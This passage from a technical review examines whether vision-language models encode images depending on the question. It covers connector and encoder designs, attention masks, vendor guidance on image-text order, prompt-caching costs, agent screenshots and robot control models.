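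Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, put the question into the connector. Their model uses a query transformer, a small network between the vision encoder and the language model, and it works in four steps:

1. The frozen vision encoder processes the image without the question.
2. The query transformer starts with a fixed number of learned vectors, called queries. In its self-attention layers, these queries attend to the words of the instruction.
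3. The queries, which now carry information about the instruction, attend to the encoder's output and collect visual features from it.
4. A linear layer converts the resulting vectors to the language model's size, and the language model receives them together with the instruction.

If the instruction asks about the colour of a car, the queries can collect more information about the car and less about the trees. The image tokens that reach the language model therefore change with the question, even though the encoder's output stays the same.

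Dai and colleagues tested this by removing the instruction from the query transformer while still giving it to the language model. Both versions used the same language model and vision encoder. Without the instruction in the query transformer, the average score on the datasets used in training fell from 94.1 to 89.8. On datasets the model hadn't trained on, accuracy fell from 48.4 to 45.9 percent for GQA and from 70.4 to 63.4 percent for ScienceQA. These losses are larger than one would expect from most of the mask experiments.

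The question is probably more valuable here because the connector's output is small. The language model can't get a detail from the encoder if the query transformer left it out. Without the question, the same few vectors have to cover every possible question. Less has to be left out when the decoder receives 2,305 image tokens, so the result may not carry over to models such as Qwen3-VL.

The instruction can also contain facts about the image. For datasets whose images contain text, Dai and colleagues added words found by a text-recognition system to the instruction. On those datasets, the query transformer could use the recognized text as well as the user's question, which may account for part of the higher average.

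A model can also use the question to set how much each layer of the vision encoder contributes. Early layers tend to keep edges and textures, while later ones represent objects and scenes. *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a connector that weights groups of layers differently depending on the instruction. If a feature has the value 2 in an early layer and 6 in a late one, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for one question give 2.8, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for another give 5.2. The encoder runs the same way for both questions, but the decoder receives different image tokens.

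Replacing the instruction-guided weights with a plain average lowered the model's scores. Using a single encoder layer lowered them even more, so a large part of the benefit came from using several layers. The plain average removes both the learned weights and the instruction, so a better control for measuring the instruction's effect would be learned weights that stay the same for every question.

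### Changing the vision encoder itself

*Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) goes one step further back with a method called QA-ViT. An ordinary encoder computes features $F_V = \mathcal{V}(I)$ from the image $I$ alone. QA-ViT changes this to

$$F_{VQ} = \mathcal{V}(I \mid Q)$$

where $Q$ is the question. One added module encodes the question and converts it into a form that the vision encoder can use. A second module fuses the result with the visual features inside the encoder, whose original weights stay frozen. The connector and language model work as before.

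This lets the question influence the image while the encoder is still combining patches into objects. Given the question "What does the small sign say?", the encoder could in principle preserve the letters on the sign instead of summarizing the street. The method also adds parameters, which could improve results even without a question. A fair test would therefore compare it with an encoder that has the same extra modules but doesn't receive the question.

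Lee and colleagues provide indirect evidence that image tokens suited to a task can help greatly. They trained GLM-5.2's connector on 1,000 examples of one visual task at a time, with the encoder and language model frozen. Accuracy rose from 26.2 to 56.4 percent on matching points between images, from 53.8 to 76.9 percent on comparing art styles, and only from 40.0 to 45.8 percent on counting.

Each connector's goal was fixed in training, so it encodes an image the same way whatever the user asks. The experiment shows that a language model can perform much better when it receives more suitable image tokens, but not that a question could produce them. The connector trained to match points also raised the average on the other 13 tasks from 41.8 to 45.5 percent, so part of what it learned was generally useful.

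In a small test, Beyer and colleagues had PaliGemma describe one element, such as a button, on a phone screen. They indicated the element either by drawing a red box around it, which changed the pixels that the vision encoder received, or by giving its coordinates in the text, which the image tokens could use only in the decoder. The best scores, which measure agreement with human descriptions, were nearly identical at 135.99 with the box and 135.28 with the coordinates. Giving the element's location to the encoder therefore had no clear advantage over giving it to the decoder. A question such as "Which of these signs is damaged?" might give a different result, because the model can't tell where to look until it has processed the image.

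### Cross-attention and diffusion models

Some models keep the image out of the decoder's sequence. In DeepMind's Flamingo and similar designs, the language model has extra cross-attention layers in which text tokens attend to a separate set of image vectors. The question therefore affects only which information the text tokens select from those vectors, as in an image-first prompt with a causal mask. It does not change the image vectors, even if it comes before the image in the prompt.

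Cross-attention models are more restrictive than an image-first decoder in one way. A decoder with image tokens in its sequence updates them from layer to layer, but a cross-attention model uses the same image vectors at every cross-attention layer. InstructBLIP's query transformer also uses cross-attention, but its queries attend to the instruction before it creates new vectors from the image, so the encoding depends on the question.

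In diffusion-based vision-language models with full attention, every position can attend to every other one, so the image tokens can use the question wherever it appears in the prompt. These models start the answer as a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing strictly from left to right. They process the sequence again at each step.

Image tokens can also use the unfinished answer. If the question is "What is he holding?" and the model has filled in "a red", the image tokens can attend to those words before the model chooses the noun. This doesn't reveal the answer during training, because the words the model has to predict are blank.

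If a diffusion model scored better than an ordinary decoder, that would still be weak evidence that question-dependent encoding helps, because the two models differ in their attention mask, training objective and way of generating answers. To isolate the effect of giving the image tokens access to the question, researchers would have to train two diffusion models that differ only in whether the image tokens can attend to the text.

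### Processing the image again for each question

A model whose image states depend on the question must recompute them for a follow-up question. The designs differ in how much they must recompute.

| Design | Do the image states depend on the question? | Image processing to repeat for a new question |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, image first | No | None |
| Image-only mask, image first | No | None |
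| Cross-attention to fixed image vectors | No | None |
| Causal mask, question first | Yes | Decoder |
| Modality-mutual or prefix-LM mask | Yes | Decoder |
| Connector that receives the question | Yes | Connector and decoder |
| Vision encoder that receives the question | Yes | Encoder from the point where the question enters, connector and decoder |
| Diffusion model with full attention | Yes | Decoder, usually at every step of writing the answer |

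For ten questions about an image with 2,305 tokens, an image-first model with a causal mask processes the image tokens once. A model with a modality-mutual mask must process them ten times, for a total of 23,050 tokens, to encode the image separately for each question. The 2 percent of extra links in its mask adds little computation by comparison.

The model could also reuse the image states from the first question for all the others. This takes less compute, but the model would then answer a follow-up about the sky using image tokens it had encoded for a question about a car. The loss might be small, since the states would still contain a lot of general information about the picture. Wang and colleagues split every conversation in their training data into separate single-question examples, so their results can't show how large the loss would be.

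## The order used in chat, agent and robot systems

The same model can receive an image before or after the question, depending on the product. Anthropic advises developers to put an image before the question about it, but when its Claude models operate a computer, the user gives them a task first and the screenshots arrive afterwards.

### What developers recommend

Claude models work best when images come before text, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's current guide to sending images to Claude. Anthropic compares this to its advice to put long documents before the query in text prompts. It adds that images placed after text still perform well, but gives no figures for either order. Anthropic made the same recommendation, with the same comparison, in a guide from the time of Claude 3.

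Google's guides disagree on whether a single image should go before or after the text in a prompt. The guide for the Interactions API, through which developers send requests to Gemini models, recommends putting the text first. *Image understanding*, a version of the same guide for another interface, recommends putting the image first. The choice of interface doesn't explain the difference, since Google's guide to uploading files also uses the Interactions API but recommends putting a single image first because the model "might perform better".

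None of the three guides explains why order matters. Google also recommended the image-first order in an older guide for Gemini 2.0, so the text-first advice is the exception and may be a mistake. Still, the advice is prominent because it appears in the guide for the Interactions API, which Schmid (2026), in *Getting started with the Gemini Interactions API*, calls Google's primary interface for Gemini.

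Neither OpenAI's image guide for models such as GPT-6 Astra nor Meta's *Image understanding*, the guide for its Muse Spark model, gives advice on the order of images and text. Meta's code samples put the text first, but code samples are weak evidence of what works best. Google recommends putting the text last, yet some code samples on the same page put it first.

Gan and colleagues note that examples in the official documents for the open models Qwen-VL and InternVL put the image first. Abhinandan and colleagues found that most model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, recommend this order without giving a reason.

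These recommendations show how developers expect people to use their models, but not why one order works better. Testing different orders on closed models would help, but Abhinandan et al. and Gan et al. tested only open models. *Replay Before You Reply* tested repeated prompts on closed models, but those tests don't measure how much accuracy the models lose when the question comes first.

### When the software chooses the order

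A chat template, the code that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, can change the order of the user's text and images. The LLaVA-1.5 template on Hugging Face puts all the images in a message before all the text. If someone writes "Is this sign damaged?" and attaches a photograph below it, the model still receives the photograph first.

If researchers use this template to compare the two orders without checking its output, they can unknowingly give the model the same prompt twice and find no difference in accuracy.

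The template only reorders content within a message. If the user asks about the sign in one message and sends the photograph in the next, the question stays before the image, so the image tokens can depend on it.

In chat apps, people usually type a question and then add an image, according to Gan and colleagues. The order in the prompt may differ, because the app assembles the prompt before sending it to the model.

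### Storing an image for many questions

With prefix caching, companies can keep part of the key-value cache after a request ends and reuse it when another request begins with the same tokens. OpenAI requires the whole cached prefix to match, and its *Prompt Caching 201* lists images among the content a prefix can include. When the image comes first, its cached states can be reused for many questions because they don't depend on the question, as proved earlier.

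Take ten separate questions of 27 tokens each about one image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. OpenAI charges for this image as 1,229 tokens in GPT-6 Astra. Storing tokens costs 1.25 times the ordinary price, and each reuse costs 0.1 times. With the image first, the cost of the image is therefore

$$1{,}229 \times (1.25 + 9 \times 0.1) \approx 2{,}642$$

ordinary tokens. The table leaves out the system message and the answers.

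| | Image-first with caching | Question-first |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens processed | 1,229 | 12,290 |
| Question tokens processed | 270 | 270 |
| Total tokens processed | 1,499 | 12,560 |
| Cost in ordinary input tokens | about 2,912 | 12,560 |

Putting the image first saves 11,061 tokens of processing, or 88 percent. Putting the question first costs about 4.3 times as much, because the prompts stop matching at the first word that differs and the model has to process the image again for each question.

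OpenAI's default setting for recent models stores the prompt up to the end of the latest user message. If that message contains both the image and the question, a separate request with a different question won't match the stored prompt and will miss this saving. Developers can avoid this by marking the end of the shared content before the question.

Question-first order takes no more computation than image-first order if all ten questions belong to one conversation. Only the first question can come before the image. The other nine come after it, so the model can reuse the image's stored states for them.

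The saving can even be a reason to put the text first, if the instructions stay the same and the images change. Suppose a company extracts data from ten receipts, repeating 2,000 tokens of instructions for each one. At the same prices, putting the instructions first reduces their total cost from the price of 20,000 ordinary tokens to the price of 4,300. It also allows the image tokens to depend on the instructions.

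### What caching suggests about closed models

Companies disclose little about how their closed models work, but caching provides some indirect evidence. OpenAI reuses stored states when the later part of a prompt changes. If an image's states depended on the question after it, the states stored for one question would be wrong for the next. OpenAI's models therefore probably encode an image without using the text that follows it.

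OpenAI also lets developers process shared material before a user asks anything. If this material includes an image, the image's states can't depend on the user's question. The image tokens could still attend to one another in both directions, as in Gemma 3, since that would not prevent reusing the states.

An older caching rule for Claude is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* warned that adding or removing an image anywhere in the prompt would invalidate the cache. With a causal mask, though, adding an image after the stored part would leave the stored states unchanged. The service may have added hidden text to the start of any prompt with images, but the rule alone doesn't show the cause.

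### Chats and agents in which text comes first

The table shows what image tokens can depend on in common situations, assuming that the model uses a causal mask.

| Situation | Image tokens can depend on | Image tokens cannot depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Task in the system prompt | The task | Questions after the image |
| Photograph, then a question | The system prompt | The question |
| Follow-up about an old photograph | Text before the photograph | The follow-up |
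| New photograph in a later turn | Earlier questions, answers and images | The question after the new photograph |
| Screenshot taken by an agent | The task and earlier steps | Later steps or changes to the task |
| Enlarged crop made after the question | The question and the original image | Later text |
| Robot camera image, then an instruction | Any text before the image | The instruction |

A system prompt comes before every image in a conversation, but it doesn't always contain a task. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the system prompt is an instruction to answer like a pirate, followed by the image and then the question "What are these?" The image tokens can depend on the pirate instruction, but it gives no clue about what to look for. A roofing company's system prompt, such as "Find any cracked tiles", would provide that clue.

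When Muse Spark has to locate objects, Meta recommends keeping the system prompt minimal and putting the instruction next to the image in the user's message. Its samples put the instruction before the image, so the image tokens could depend on the instruction if Meta's software keeps that order.

Later turns of a chat mix the two orders. In another example from the *Transformers documentation*, a user uploads a picture of a stop sign, asks what it shows and then asks for more detail. Only a picture uploaded after these questions could have tokens that depend on them.

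For messages with several images, Anthropic recommends putting a short label, such as "Image 1:", before each image, and its examples put the question at the end. In this order, the second image's tokens can depend on the first image and both labels, but not on a final request to compare the two images.

Agents usually receive their task before any screenshots. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Oslo. The agent opens a website, receives a screenshot, clicks a button and receives another. The tokens of both screenshots can depend on the word "cheapest". If the user then asks for the fastest flight instead, only the tokens of later screenshots can depend on the new request.

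Anthropic notes that each request resends the full conversation history. The new instruction still comes after the old screenshots in the sequence, so it can't affect how the model encodes them. For the instruction to affect a screenshot's encoding, the agent would have to take a new screenshot, or its software would have to copy an old one to a position after the instruction.

The original task can also be far from the latest screenshot. In recent Claude models, a screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels takes 2,691 tokens, so 20 of them take 53,820. The latest screenshot's tokens can still attend to the task, but the model may make little use of it at that distance. If the agent writes its goal before each step, the next screenshot's tokens can also attend to that nearer text.

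### Cropping the image after the question

An agent can also ask for a closer view of part of an image. If someone uploads a street photograph and then asks what is written on a small sign, the original image tokens can't depend on the question. The model can use a tool to crop the sign, and the software adds the crop to the end of the conversation, so the crop's tokens can depend on the question and on everything the model has processed since.

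As with the highlighting method described earlier, the question also determines which pixels the vision encoder receives.

A crop from the original image can preserve detail that is lost when the whole image is shrunk. For recent Claude models, Anthropic shrinks an image of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels to 2,576 × 1,449. A sign that was 400 × 400 pixels in the original then covers about 268 × 268 pixels, or roughly 90 tokens. Cropping the sign from the original at full size gives it 225 tokens.

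Cropping also gives the model more visual detail, so a better answer after cropping doesn't show that question-dependent encoding helped. Researchers could separate the two effects by placing the same crop before the question in one test and after it in another.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* describes marking part of an image in a photo editor before uploading the image, which is a simpler way to point that part out. The mark is part of the pixels, so the image tokens can depend on it even when the written question comes last.

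### Robot instructions after the camera image

Some robot systems put the instruction after the image. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted vision-language models to control simulated robot arms. Each prompt contains a camera image, an instruction such as "pick up cube" and a learned action token. A small network converts the action token's final state into movements.

The image tokens are therefore the same whether the robot has to pick up a cube or a spoon.

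Google designed PaliGemma so that image tokens could attend to the task. Zhang and colleagues instead put only the image in the part of the prompt with two-way attention and left the instruction in the causal part, so the image tokens could not attend to the instruction.

They chose the formats to match each model's earlier training and did not test placing the instruction before the image. They tested Qwen2.5-VL with and without its usual system prompt, but kept the instruction after the image in both cases. Of the two benchmarks, Calvin measures the average number of tasks the robot completes in a sequence of five, and SimplerEnv Bridge measures the percentage of successful attempts.

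| Model | Calvin, with system prompt | Calvin, without | Bridge, with system prompt | Bridge, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.856 | 3.844 | 48.00 | 46.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.057 | 3.947 | 46.75 | 44.00 |

The familiar format did slightly better in all four comparisons, but the Bridge differences were only about one and three attempts out of 96. The results provide little evidence about the effect of instruction order, because the image tokens could not depend on the instruction in either format.

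A robot's camera image changes as the robot moves, while its instruction stays the same, so caching is little reason to put the image first. Putting the instruction first would let the model reuse the instruction's cached states, but this would save almost no computation for an instruction as short as "pick up cube".

Question-dependent encoding could matter more. Zhang and colleagues identify the vision encoder as the main bottleneck in these robot policies. Training it on information relevant to control improved performance, even when they kept it fixed during later robot training. This suggests that better image tokens can help a robot, but the encoder still processes the image without the instruction. Training two otherwise identical policies, one with the instruction before the image and one after, would show whether the instruction can improve the image tokens further. The interface-grounding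 model described earlier gained a few points from text-first training, and finding a button on a screen is fairly similar to finding a cube on a table.
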